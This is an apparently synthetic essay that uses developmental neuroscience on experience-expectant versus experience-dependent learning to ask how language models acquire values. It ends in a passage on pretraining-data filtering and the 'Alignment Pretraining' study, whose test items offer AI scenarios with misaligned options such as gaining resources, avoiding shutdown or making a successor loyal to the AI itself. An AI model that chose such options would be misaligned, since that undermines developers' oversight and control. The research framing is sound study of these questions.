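# Experience-expectant and experience-dependent learning as a way to understand how language models acquire values

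## Two ways experience shapes a brain, and how a language model is trained

Developmental neuroscientists use the terms experience-expectant and experience-dependent learning for two ways that experience changes a brain. In experience-expectant learning, development prepares a system, and input that nearly every member of the species receives then completes it. The standard example is sight, where a kitten's visual cortex finishes its wiring with the help of light and shapes, which practically every kitten sees. Experience-dependent learning stores information particular to one individual's history, such as where the food is, and the brain isn't prepared for that specific content. William Greenough and two colleagues at the University of Illinois proposed the terms in 1987.

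Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also go through a long early stage of learning, followed by shorter, more specific ones. They develop value-relevant dispositions, which are stable behavioural tendencies that affect what a model favours, refuses or protects. Examples include honesty, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and self-preservation. Researchers disagree about where these tendencies come from. Later training might complete or select something that training on general text has already prepared, or it might add something new. These two possibilities resemble Greenough's two categories, but this is only an analogy, and it could be a poor one. Judging it requires knowing fairly exactly what the neuroscience claims and which of those claims are tentative.

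### The 1987 proposal

Before 1987, researchers usually described the effects of early experience in terms of a "critical period" or "sensitive period". The biologist Patrick Bateson had likened the traditional concept to a window that opens briefly, with experience influencing development only while the window is open. For a kitten's vision, the window might open when the eyes do and close a few weeks later. In *Experience and Brain Development*, Greenough, Black and Wallace (1987) accepted this as a label but complained that it explains very little beyond timing. It doesn't explain what kind of information gets in, what changes in the tissue, or why evolution would expose an animal to the risk of missing the window. They therefore sorted the effects of experience by the type of information the brain stores and by the mechanism that stores it.

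Experience-expectant storage deals with information that has been everywhere in a species' environment for much of its evolutionary history, such as the sight of borders between light and dark. The brain produces more synapses (connections between nerve cells) than it can keep, on a schedule that doesn't depend on experience. Experience then activates some of them, and that activity determines which ones survive. The word "expectant" is figurative and refers to the surplus of synapses, since the animal doesn't anticipate anything.

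Experience-dependent storage handles information that differs between animals in both timing and content. A brain cannot form the right connections in advance for a burrow the animal has never seen. According to the 1987 account, it forms new synapses in response to the experience, in the regions that process it.

An animal that misses expected input at the right age may stay impaired for life, but Greenough and colleagues argued that relying on this input also has advantages. Genes then need only outline the wiring roughly, and a sensory system that takes its details from reliable input can perform much better than one that doesn't. For example, Knudsen (2004), in *Sensitive Periods in the Development of the Brain and Behavior*, describes how the circuits for stereoscopic depth calibrate themselves to the exact distance between the individual's eyes, which genes could not specify in advance.

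### Depriving kittens of sight

Most of the evidence for experience-expectant learning comes from experiments that deprive animals of normal vision, many of which Greenough and colleagues review. When a kitten's eyes open, somewhat less than half of the neurons in its primary visual cortex respond selectively to the orientation of a line or the direction of its movement. After several weeks in normal light, nearly all of them are sensitive to orientation. Without patterned light, the neurons gradually lose their initial selectivity, so visual input maintains the system as well as completing its development. Later exposure repairs some of the damage, but less after longer deprivation. In animals whose two eyes have overlapping fields of view, about half of the neurons never recover.

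A prepared system that receives distorted input develops an abnormal organisation. Cats that saw only vertical or only horizontal stripes while growing up had neurons that fired most strongly to lines near the angle they had seen, and they were better at resolving lines at that angle. The outer dendrites of their neurons, the branches that receive most incoming connections, were oriented roughly 90 degrees apart in the two groups. Cats raised under a stroboscope, with flashes so brief that they saw a series of still pictures, had far fewer cells that respond to motion.

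In the best-known experiment, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one of an animal's eyes. When the eye was reopened later, the animal saw very badly through it, and the harm was much greater and longer-lasting than when both eyes had been shut. This suggests that the two eyes compete for space in the visual cortex, because if lack of input alone caused the harm, closing both eyes should be at least as damaging. In a normal adult monkey, the inputs from the two eyes end in alternating bands about 400 microns wide. Early in life the two sets of endings overlap, and both then retreat until the bands are sharp. If one eye stays closed, its endings retreat further than usual, and the open eye's endings keep space they would normally lose. Muscles lose connections in a similar way. Each muscle fibre in a newborn rat receives connections from several motor neurons, and within two weeks all but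 one have disappeared.

Age alone does not end the period when experience can shape a kitten's vision. Sensitivity to the closure of one eye normally peaks within the first two months, and a closure that begins after three or four months has a negligible effect. But when Max Cynader and Donald Mitchell kept kittens in the dark until the age of six, eight or ten months, the animals were still highly sensitive. Greenough and colleagues suggest that the competition between connections needs activity to finish, so it is still incomplete in a kitten kept in the dark. Relatively small amounts of normal vision seem to protect an animal against later deprivation. The effect of closing one eye also depends on norepinephrine, a signalling chemical. Depleting it in the brain prevented the usual shift of control to the open eye, and supplying it again directly to the visual cortex let the shift happen.

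Experience affects the production of surplus synapses less than it affects their selection. According to *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain*, rapid synapse production in the primary visual cortex of rhesus macaques begins two months before term and ends about 61 days after birth. Monkeys born early see light sooner but produce synapses at the same rate, though their synapses appear to mature faster.

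### Rats in complex cages

The main evidence for experience-dependent learning comes from comparing rats in three kinds of housing. Some lived in groups of about a dozen in large cages full of objects that the experimenters changed and rearranged every day. Others lived in pairs or small groups in standard cages, and the rest lived alone. Greenough and colleagues preferred the term "complex" to the more common "enriched" for the first condition, because such a cage is enriched only compared with the ordinary life of a laboratory rat.

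Rats from the complex cages generally did better on difficult mazes. They also had 20 to 25% more synapses per neuron in the upper visual cortex, or about 2,000 more, than rats that had lived alone. In one experiment, rats that lived in small cages inside the complex environment, where they could look but not explore, showed almost no gain in maze performance.

The effect has no obvious age limit. Dendrites also grew when young adult and middle-aged rats moved into complex housing. As of 1987, nobody had counted synapses directly in adults under these conditions. Greenough and colleagues inferred from the dendrite growth that synapses had increased too, because the two measures were correlated in younger animals.

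Fen-Lei Chang and Greenough tested whether the growth reflected stored information or was just an effect of stress, exercise or stimulation. They surgically separated the two halves of rats' brains and covered one eye with an opaque contact lens during maze training. Most fibres from a rat's eye cross to the opposite side of the brain, so the visual part of the training reached mainly one hemisphere. Neurons in that hemisphere's visual cortex had more dendritic branches than those in the other, whereas a hormone or a general change in metabolism should have affected both. Similarly, training rats to reach for food with one forepaw produced extra branching in the forelimb area of the opposite hemisphere, but no matching difference in the hindlimb area.

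The new synapses could arise in two ways. The infant mechanism may never stop, so that the adult brain keeps producing surplus synapses at random and experience confirms a few of them. Or experience may trigger the formation of new synapses. Greenough and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation, partly because synapses in slices of hippocampus (a region important for memory) formed within 10 to 15 minutes of electrical stimulation, too fast for slow background turnover. Clusters of protein-making machinery, which seem to mark synapses under construction, were also more frequent in rats from complex cages. They acknowledged that both lines of evidence are indirect.

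Even on their preferred view, the new synapses probably form without much pattern at first, and activity then selects among them, so selection happens in both kinds of learning. The two differ in whether the brain's own schedule or a particular event starts the process, and in whether it affects a whole sensory system or only the regions that are active.

### Learning to fear snakes

Seeing stripes and solving mazes are very different from holding a value. A fear is more like a value, because it is a lasting tendency to avoid something.

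People commonly fear snakes and spiders and rarely fear hammers or electrical outlets, though hammers and outlets probably hurt people at least as often. The psychologist Martin Seligman proposed that evolution prepared humans to acquire some fears quickly. Human volunteers are poor subjects for testing this because they have all heard about snakes. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, used monkeys from a laboratory colony that had never encountered a snake or a flower.

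In Cook and Mineka's first experiment, 22 monkeys watched videotapes of another monkey behaving with intense fear. The filmed monkey had been facing a live snake and a very large toy snake, but Cook and Mineka edited the tape so that it seemed to be reacting to smaller toy snakes in one version and to silk flowers in the other. The fearful behaviour was the same in both. Each observer watched one version over 12 sessions. Before and after the sessions, the experimenters timed how long each monkey took to reach across a toy snake or a flower for food, and counted signs of disturbance such as grimacing or clutching the cage. Both groups reached quickly beforehand. Afterwards, the monkeys that had watched fear of snakes were much slower and more disturbed around the toy snakes, while those that had watched fear of flowers behaved as they had before.

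A second experiment, with 20 other monkeys, used a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. This time every monkey saw both objects on tape, one paired with fear and the other with calm. Only the monkeys that saw fear of the crocodile acquired a fear, and they feared only the crocodile. This rules out the explanation that a frightening film makes monkeys generally nervous of reptiles, because the monkeys that saw fear of the rabbit should then have become wary of the crocodile too. Flowers were also noticeable enough for monkeys to learn about. In a companion experiment, monkeys learned to use flowers as a signal for reward about as quickly as they learned to use snakes.

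These monkeys were not afraid at first, but they were predisposed to become afraid of certain things after watching a frightened companion. This fits neither of Greenough's categories neatly, because the content of the fear is partly prepared, but the fear appears only after an event that some individuals may never witness. The order of experiences also matters. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* describes another study by Mineka and Cook, in which monkeys that first watched a calm companion with snakes later acquired less fear from a frightened one, or none.

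This evidence has limits. Cook and Mineka ran their last test only two to five days after the videotapes ended, although snake fear had lasted three months in their earlier work. They could not tell whether monkeys carry something like a template of a snake or respond to some simpler feature, and they admitted that there is little direct evidence that crocodiles prey on rhesus monkeys. *Lesions of either anterior orbitofrontal cortex or ventrolateral prefrontal cortex* reports that some captive-bred monkeys fear snakes without any lesson, so the amount of input the fear needs may vary. The advantage of snakes also does not always appear in people. In *Fear Conditioning to Subliminal Fear Relevant and Non Fear Relevant Stimuli*, volunteers learned to associate threat with masked pictures of wallabies as readily as with masked pictures of snakes.

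### Attachment in Romanian institutions

Human infants ordinarily form selective attachments to their caregivers by seven to nine months of age, and only extreme neglect prevents it. This looks like a mixture of the two kinds of learning. Nearly every infant has had some caregiver, so a developing brain can rely on there being one, but who that person is varies from infant to infant. Knudsen describes the same mixture in ducklings, which hatch with broad predispositions about what a parent is like and then bond with whichever nearby individual fits them best.

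Researchers could not ethically take caregivers away from children to test this, but Romania's institutions had already done so. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project tested foster care as a remedy in a randomised trial, and *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* (Nelson, Zeanah and Fox, 2019) summarises the results. The project recruited 136 children between 6 and 31 months old from six institutions. Half went to foster families that the project trained and funded, and the rest stayed in the institutions. The investigators assigned the children by drawing names from a hat, according to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*.

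Children who reached a foster family by 24 months had more secure attachments at 42 months than children who arrived later. The cut-off age varied with the outcome, so social development evidently has no single window. The cut-off was about 12 months for repetitive movements, 15 months for spoken language and 24 months for IQ measured at age four and a half. Foster care also helped with psychiatric symptoms and competence with other children, but the age of arrival made no visible difference to these. It hardly helped with attention deficit and hyperactivity.

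The age findings are weaker than the randomisation makes them look. Children were randomly assigned to foster families, but their age at placement was not randomised, and a child placed at 28 months had also spent longer in deprivation than one placed at 10 months. As *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* notes, studies of institutional care have trouble separating timing from duration. Some of the timing effects also faded. By ages 8 and 12, the children placed earlier no longer had higher IQs than those placed later, though the foster group as a whole still had higher IQs than the children who had stayed in institutional care. Nelson and colleagues suggest that years in a good family may build alternative circuits around the early damage, or that deprivation may have kept the sensitive period open for longer, much as darkness did for the kittens.

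Other evidence on age is mixed. In a study of 165 children whom British families adopted from Romanian institutions, almost all the children with persistent problems of the kind deprivation causes had arrived after six months of age. Some studies of foster children find no effect of age. *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care*, a systematic review, points out that most of these studies covered a narrow range of ages. In one, every infant had been placed between 6.5 and 19 months, so the study could not have detected a change at two years.

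### What a sensitive period is, and where the distinction blurs

A sensitive period is a stage of development when a given input has a larger or more lasting effect than it has later. Frankenhuis and Walasek (2019), in *Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods*, define it similarly, by comparing the effects of the same experience at different times. Their definition allows for later change and does not mention synapses or any other mechanism, so it can apply to plants, and one could at least ask whether an artificial network has sensitive periods. Knudsen uses "critical period" for a sensitive period whose effects are irreversible. Bedny (2024), in *Neuroplasticity*, notes that some scholars use the two terms as synonyms, and Nelson and colleagues write "critical period" throughout while acknowledging that they nearly always mean it in the weaker sense of a sensitive period.

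Barn owls show why reversibility needs a separate test. An owl locates its prey by ear, and its brain uses vision to calibrate the map of where sounds come from. Knudsen's laboratory raised young owls in prism spectacles that shifted everything they saw to one side, and the owls' auditory maps shifted to match. According to *Brain Development, V*, the ability to adapt to the prisms ends between 70 and 200 days of age, earliest in owls kept in small cages and latest in owls kept in an aviary where they can fly. Yet owls that had grown up with the prisms and lived in an aviary could recover normal hearing at any age once the spectacles came off, probably because the wiring for normal hearing is nearly in place at birth.

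Knudsen's general hypothesis is that experience in a sensitive period makes certain patterns of connection very stable. Connections can still change substantially afterwards, but within the architecture formed during that period. Knudsen compares the possible patterns to a landscape with a ball resting in it. Innate influences carve the first valleys, and early experience reshapes them, making some patterns easier to settle into and harder to leave.

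Later research also showed that pruning is only part of the mechanism, since closing one eye makes the open eye's nerve fibres grow extensive new branches. Molecular signals help open and close the periods, according to *The Role of GABAergic Inhibition in Ocular Dominance Plasticity*, so a period does not end merely because a circuit has finished optimising itself.

Greenough and colleagues anticipated some of this, writing that the two processes are probably not entirely independent and that their account was probably too simple. Rodents form a burst of synapses around the time their eyes open, and deprived kittens reach a lower peak number of synapses than normal ones, so experience may help create connections early as well as prune them. Their evidence came from a limited number of brain regions, and they acknowledged that the two categories might not cover everything.

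They also made clear that the infant brain is not a blank slate. In monkeys, the inputs from the two eyes begin to separate before the eyes open. In blinded animals, the auditory cortex grows larger even though they hear the same sounds as sighted animals, so how a brain uses its input affects how that input changes it. Infants may even help produce the experience their brains need, for example by smiling and babbling at adults, who then speak to them in a suitable way.

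Frankenhuis and Walasek describe cases that the two categories miss. In many reptiles, the temperature of the nest determines an animal's sex. In many insects, temperature, day length or food determines whether a larva grows into a queen, a worker or a soldier. Every member of the species is prepared for several outcomes, and a cue that varies between individuals selects one. The information is neither universal, as experience-expectant learning requires, nor unique to one animal's history. The cue can also carry much less information than the development it triggers, since a warm nest contains no instructions for building a male.

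### How a language model is trained

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them in stages. Any counterpart to a genome must therefore lie outside the initial weights.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. Developers split a very large amount of text from web pages, books and computer code into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token probability p, the penalty, or loss, is −log p. An algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the average loss. Midtraining is a shorter stage that continues text prediction on selected documents. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text and can simulate many personas (characters with consistent traits and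 values).

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate the responses in example conversations, usually with the same loss as before. In preference optimisation, people or another model compare two responses to the same request, and training makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a second model that predicts human preferences, or from a simple check such as whether a program runs. RL has to start from something the model already does at least occasionally, whereas SFT can show it responses it would never have produced.

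Laboratories combine and repeat these stages in different ways, but every stage adjusts the same weights. At any point, developers can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and train it further in several different directions.

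## What a language model has in place of a genome

A kitten's visual cortex can rely on light because nearly all the animal's ancestors grew up with it. A language model has no ancestors, so anyone who describes part of its learning as experience-expectant has to explain what prepared the model for that experience. Two answers are reasonable, and they lead to different conclusions about values.

### Two ways to map a model onto an animal

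The more literal answer is that a model's genome is whatever exists before the model processes any text, including the architecture (how the parts of the network connect), the initial weights and the training objective, such as predicting the next token. All text in pretraining and post-training then counts as experience. AI research is the counterpart of evolution, because engineers try designs and keep those that work.

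This mapping fits one common view of what genes do. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) lists what genes might supply to a part of the brain that starts out knowing nothing, including rules for changing connections, rules for producing outputs, a large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as the speed of learning, which can change as the animal grows. Developers put the same kinds of things into the code that trains a network.

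On the literal mapping, a model has no evolved expectation of social or moral input, such as caregivers or promises. The usual architecture, the transformer, isn't specific to language. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that transformers learn patterns equally well from audio, video or text. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that models are much closer to blank slates than people are, because a human brain starts with its regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. If this mapping is right, everything a model learns about honesty is experience-dependent by definition.

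The other answer divides training into stages, in which pretraining supplies the preparation and post-training supplies the input that completes it. Karpathy calls pretraining a "crappy evolution", meaning the practical way to reach a starting point from which reinforcement learning can work. At OpenAI, he had worked on an agent that learned to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Such an agent, if it starts without useful representations, presses keys more or less at random, almost never earns a reward and so hardly learns. Developers now build such agents on pretrained language models, and these agents are far more competent. This shows that later training can depend heavily on earlier training, though the example concerns a skill rather than a value.

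Patel objected that evolution mostly provides an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining provides the knowledge itself. Karpathy partly agreed, but distinguished the facts that pretraining stores from the general problem-solving circuits it builds, such as those that let a model pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Karpathy would like to remove many of the facts and keep the circuits. For values, however, the stored knowledge may matter most. A base model has processed a vast number of descriptions of honest doctors and crooked salesmen, and post-training can draw on them. Amodei, probably more accurately, places pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning, with no exact counterpart to either.

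One weakness of the staged mapping is that nothing comparable to natural selection chose ordinary pretraining text for its ability to make post-training work. Natural selection favoured a visual cortex that needs light partly because light reliably arrived. A base model's readiness to become an assistant is mostly a side effect of learning to predict text, except where developers choose some of that text with the assistant in mind. Developers also choose the post-training, whereas natural selection had no control over whether light arrived.

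Still, one advantage of the staged mapping is that experiments can prove it wrong. It implies that the effect of post-training depends on what the base model learned beforehand. Developers can train two base models on different text and then give both the same post-training, or post-train copies of one checkpoint in different ways. The equivalent experiment on children would need two populations with different evolutionary histories. The literal mapping makes no such prediction, because it classifies all text as experience, whatever effect the text has.

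### How human values get started

Any claim that pretraining prepares a model for values the way evolution prepares a child assumes some account of what evolution does for the child. AI safety researchers have argued about this at length because they hope to learn from it how to give a machine values.

The researcher Alex Turner argued that genes can't directly attach a feeling to an abstract idea. Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees. The AI will eventually learn the concept of a tree, but before training the engineers can't know where in the network the concept will form or how the network will encode it, so they can't write code that detects thoughts about trees and rewards them. According to Turner, the same problem applies to the genome and the fear of death. A child learns what death is, but the concept forms in a part of the cortex that probably differs from person to person,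 so genes can't directly wire it to fear. Turner applied the same reasoning to cheating on a partner, seeking power and noticing that somebody has high status.

Signals from the senses arrive at predictable places, so genes could specify a circuit that receives input from the retina and responds to something like a baby's face. Turner concluded that human values grow from fairly simple circuits like this, combined with a lot of learning.

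Genes might be able to wire up learned concepts if those concepts form in roughly the same place in everyone. Turner argued against this explanation because people born blind develop a very different layout of functional areas, yet they care about other people too. By October 2024, Turner was less certain and had raised the estimated chance that genes gain direct access to several such concepts from about 4% to 30%. Turner changed the estimate because of gradient routing, a technique that confines what a network learns from chosen data to a chosen part of the network. If engineers can steer concepts to known locations, genes might be able to as well.

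Byrnes agrees with much of this but gives the innate part a larger role. He proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex and the cerebellum, learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless to the animal at first. The remainder, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth and steers the learning. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects a bird overhead and connects directly to a circuit for running away. A bird might be born able to judge a good song but unable to sing one, and then learn by trial and error a song that biologists would rightly call innate. Byrnes isn't sure how many neuroscientists would accept this division.

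Byrnes also suggests a way around Turner's obstacle. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* proposes that crude innate detectors respond to faces, voices and touch. When they signal that a person is present, a second system updates its model of what thoughts about people look like in that particular brain. When nobody is there, the updating stops but the model keeps running, so it can respond to the thought of someone suffering far away, even a stranger. The genome therefore doesn't have to specify where the brain stores the concept of a person, as long as it provides detectors that respond when the concept is likely to be active. This is a hypothesis about the brain, but it shows that Turner's premise doesn't rule out fairly specific innate influences on values.

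The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought that Turner's view left far too little to the genes. He replied that genes never have to find a finished concept, because a genetic variant builds a slightly different brain and spreads if that brain works better. He added that, by Turner's reasoning, evolution couldn't have produced a spine or a heart either. This analogy is weaker than it looks, because a spine doesn't get its structure from learning, and Turner's argument applies only to things that do.

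Miller's evidence from heritability is harder to dismiss. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences between them. A 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits found an average heritability of 49%, and the figure for political values is about 40%. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Miller thought such increases were hard to explain if genes only set up a few simple reward circuits before birth.

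Byrnes, who accepts the twin studies, expected the increase. Someone might be born with drives that make authoritarian ideas appealing but not hold those ideas as a child because they haven't heard them yet. Adults encounter more ideas and can adopt the ones that suit them. Turner's side likewise replied that they had expected genes to explain about half of the variation, and that their theory was about how genes act. Heritability can't show how genes act, because a figure of 0.4 is compatible with both a detailed innate political module and a general difference in fearfulness that affects politics only indirectly.

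All three accounts imply that a network with random weights has no values, but they differ on what it would need to acquire them. If Turner is right, developers are in the genome's position before training, because they can't refer in code to a concept of honesty that the network hasn't learned. After pretraining, developers, unlike genes, can write the word "honest" or an example of an honest answer, and the text will activate whatever concept the model has learned. On Byrnes's view, a language model has the learning part of a brain without the steering part, and the scores in reinforcement learning are the nearest substitute for steering. If Miller is right that human values depend on many evolved adaptations, a model trained on text learns from what people wrote but lacks the adaptations that led them to write it. Its behaviour might therefore resemble theirs in familiar situations and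 differ elsewhere.

### Can a good upbringing be enough?

A related question is whether the right experience could make up for missing drives. In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri imagines an AI with a loving family and playmates, and argues that for a sufficiently capable AI, the training data and procedure matter more than the hardware, architecture or learning algorithm. To predict what a chatbot will write about ancient Rome, for example, it's more useful to read about Rome than to study the chatbot's weights. Networks that work well tend to form similar concepts, and Viteri expects their values to converge too, because values are made of concepts.

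In the discussion that followed, Byrnes replied that a rock raised in the same loving family would just sit there. Viteri objected that a rock isn't an AI, so Byrnes substituted a chess program that wanders around the house until it finds a board and then plays against itself for ten years. That program is an AI, but it would learn only chess. Children play with each other mostly because they want to, and that wish comes from their own brains. On this argument, a human upbringing works only on a system that already has suitable drives, and whoever builds in those drives has supplied a lot of its nature.

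The exchange then turned to systems that learn by prediction, which are closer to language models. Byrnes argued that a network trained to predict what it sees and hears in a family home would learn to ignore an internal signal for its own hunger, because the signal doesn't help to predict the video. It would produce "I'm hungry" only where other people were likely to say it. Viteri conceded that programmers have to supply something but thought that a little would be enough, such as arranging how the system's actions affect what it observes next. Byrnes accepted that an AI trained on enough observations of children might behave like a child, but insisted that it would be imitating children rather than having a childhood.

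Byrnes has the stronger argument about childhood, but the concession matters more for language models. Pretraining is imitation on an enormous scale. It can teach a model in detail how honest and dishonest people behave without making the model reliably honest or dishonest. Later training has to determine which behaviour the assistant shows, and the question is how much that training needs to contribute.

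### Five tests

A language model normally has the same number of weights throughout training, so it has no equivalent of the synapse counts that Greenough and colleagues reviewed. Their criteria can still provide behavioural tests if post-training is treated as the expected input. The only support for these tests is the reasoning behind them, because neither the 1987 paper nor the later neuroscience proposes them for language models.

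| Test | Input completes something prepared | Input adds something new |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the cue | A small amount of training produces most of the change | The change keeps growing with the amount of training |
| Reach | Behaviour changes coherently in situations the training did not cover | Behaviour changes mainly in situations like the training examples |
| Withheld input | A model that missed the input has a deficit that ordinary training does not later repair | A model that missed the input lacks the content but can learn it later as easily as before |
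| Timing | The same input has a larger or more lasting effect at one stage than at others | The input has about the same effect whenever it comes |
| Reversal | A comparable amount of contrary training does not undo the change | A comparable amount of contrary training undoes it |

A small cue can be enough for a prepared system because the system already has most of the information. For example, a fairly small amount of normal vision protects a kitten against later deprivation. But whether a cue is small depends on the comparison. Almost any pretrained model learns from fewer examples than an untrained one, so quick learning alone is weak evidence that a particular text prepared the model. It is more informative to compare two pretrained models, only one of which has seen the text that supposedly did the preparing.

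The test of reach follows from the same idea. If training on a few examples of one behaviour also changes many others, something other than the examples must have contributed to those changes. But all useful learning generalises to some extent. Amodei recalls an early model that continued a new list of house sizes and prices roughly as a regression line would. Changes that match associations in the pretraining text are a stronger sign of preparation. Suppose one base model was pretrained on stories in which flatterers are thieves, and another on stories in which flatterers are harmless. If the same training in flattery makes only the first model more likely to steal, its pretraining supplied the connection.

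The third test, which comes from the definition of experience-expectant learning, is whether missing an experience causes a developmental deficit, so that the experience no longer has its normal effect when it finally comes. Merely lacking what the experience would have taught isn't enough. A rat that has never visited a burrow doesn't know where it is, but nobody would call that a developmental deficit.

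Filtering removes chosen text before training. Under the literal mapping, that text is experience, so filtering resembles raising a kitten in the dark. Under the staged mapping, the text is part of the model's preparation, so filtering is closer to altering the kitten's genes. The clearest evidence for the staged mapping would be a filtered model that responds abnormally to ordinary post-training.

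To test whether timing matters, researchers need to give models the same amount of the same text at different points in training, then compare the finished models. The comparison is hard to interpret because text that comes early is followed by more training, which can strengthen or weaken its effect. Developers also usually change the size of the weight updates during training, so an apparent sensitive period may result from a setting they chose.

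Reversal is the least reliable of the five. According to *Use it and/or lose it*, a review of recovery after strokes, the two kinds of plasticity share cellular mechanisms and differ by degree, in how large and lasting their effects are. Barn owls reared with prisms could recover normal hearing, while people may remember an ordinary event all their lives. A model's resistance to contrary training is therefore evidence of preparation only in combination with other evidence.

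The same disposition can produce different results on different tests. Post-training might select among characters that a base model can already simulate, much as nest temperature determines the sex of some reptiles. This hypothesis predicts positive results on the tests of size and reach but makes no firm prediction about timing or reversal.

### When the stages have no separate shares

There may be no answer to the question of what percentage of a model's honesty comes from pretraining and what percentage from post-training. The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained the difficulty in 1974 with the example of two men building a wall. If both men lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't determine how much of the wall is due to each by measuring the bricks and mortar.

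An invented example shows how this could happen in a language model. Suppose some base models were trained on text that prepares them for a certain kind of post-training, and others weren't. Half of each group then gets that post-training. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the finished models misbehave.

| | Other post-training | Matching post-training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary base model | 40% | 40% |
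| Prepared base model | 40% | 20% |

Misbehaviour falls by 20 points only when a prepared model receives matching post-training. Adding the two to an ordinary model one at a time produces no change at the first step, so the whole improvement is attributed to whichever is added second. Removing either one from the combination eliminates the entire 20-point reduction, so by that measure each is responsible for 100% of the effect.

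Statisticians can still divide up the variation between models, as geneticists do when they calculate heritability. If the four groups are equally large, a third of the variation is associated with preparation, a third with post-training and a third with the combination. If nine out of ten base models are prepared, and half of the prepared and half of the unprepared models still receive the matching post-training, the share for post-training rises to about 82% and the share for preparation falls to about 9%. The shares change even though each model learns in the same way as before. If every base model were prepared, differences in preparation would explain none of the variation, but the improvement would still depend on preparation. Miller's heritability figures also describe differences within a population, so they don't measure how much of one person's politics comes from genes.

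Some apparent interactions depend only on the scale used to measure the effects. If one kind of training cuts misbehaviour from 40% to 20% in one model and from 20% to 10% in another, the reduction is 20 percentage points in the first and 10 in the second, but misbehaviour falls by half in both. Changing the scale would not remove the interaction in the table, because matching post-training has no effect on the ordinary model.

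Researchers can avoid the problem by testing all four combinations and asking what happens when one stage changes and the other stays fixed. An experiment that varies the pretraining text but gives every model the same post-training tests only two of the four. In this example, it would find either no effect or a drop of 20 points, depending on which post-training the researchers used.

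## Removing and adding text before training

Withholding text from a language model during pretraining is the most direct way to find out whether a disposition depends on something in that text. In 2025 and 2026, several groups ran such experiments on models with between 1 and 7 billion weights. These experiments are harder to interpret than those that withheld light from kittens, because a dark room contains no light, while a collection of web pages still contains a great deal about treachery after researchers delete every story about treacherous robots.

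### What a filter can show

To test whether a disposition depends on some kind of text, researchers can delete that text, train a model on the rest, and compare it with a model trained on everything. If the disposition survives, the deleted text wasn't necessary, and if the disposition weakens, the text probably contributed. Researchers can also add text to test whether more of it is enough to strengthen a disposition, given everything else in the data.

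A disposition can also survive because filters that judge hundreds of millions of documents always miss some, and a large model may not need many. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that deleting individual tokens instead of whole documents became more effective as models grew, but the largest models tested had about 7 billion weights. A much more capable model might still pick up a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses.

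Even a filter that removes every story about a computer resisting shutdown leaves many about people who refused to retire, surrender or die. A model that treats an AI as roughly a person can learn from these to resist shutdown itself. Pretraining text would then still influence the behaviour, even though the deleted stories were not needed to produce it.

If the disposition weakens after filtering, the loss of the targeted text is only one possible explanation. Filters also remove harmless documents, and researchers who want to keep training the same length have to repeat the remaining documents or add new ones. Any of these changes could affect behaviour. A good control would be another model trained after removing the same amount of text at random. A filtered model may also understand the test less well, and its confused answers can look like a change in values.

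### Four models with different text about AI

A language model processes a lot of text about AI, much of it alarming, from films about murderous computers to research papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. Developers then ask the model to act as an AI. Alex Turner used the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the possibility that the model will behave like the AIs described in that text. Misalignment here means acting against what developers and users want.

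*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens of general web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model had the ordinary data, and another had the same data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two had the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

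The filter used a word list to delete any document that contained a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "RLHF", or that combined a word for an intelligent machine with a word such as "kills" or "dangerous". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. Randomly chosen documents from the remaining data replaced the deleted ones, so the filtered model processed some text more than once. Tice and colleagues designed the list to catch all 230 documents about hostile nonhuman minds in a sample they had labelled by hand. In return, they accepted many false alarms, such as a podcast passage that mostly advertised a course on professional networking.

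To measure misalignment, Tice and colleagues used 4,174 questions that each described a situation and offered two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The misaligned option usually gives the AI something useful for almost any goal, such as more resources or protection from shutdown. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, wrote the questions, basing 2,671 on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety and the other 1,503 on a textbook.

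The synthetic documents covered only the article questions. For each question, other models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chose well, and about as many in which it chose badly. The documents included news stories, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction. Those about good behaviour often described the AI considering the bad option and explained why it rejected it.

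The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last two columns show results on the article questions after all four models received the same post-training.

| Training text | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, prompt asking for good conduct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
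| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
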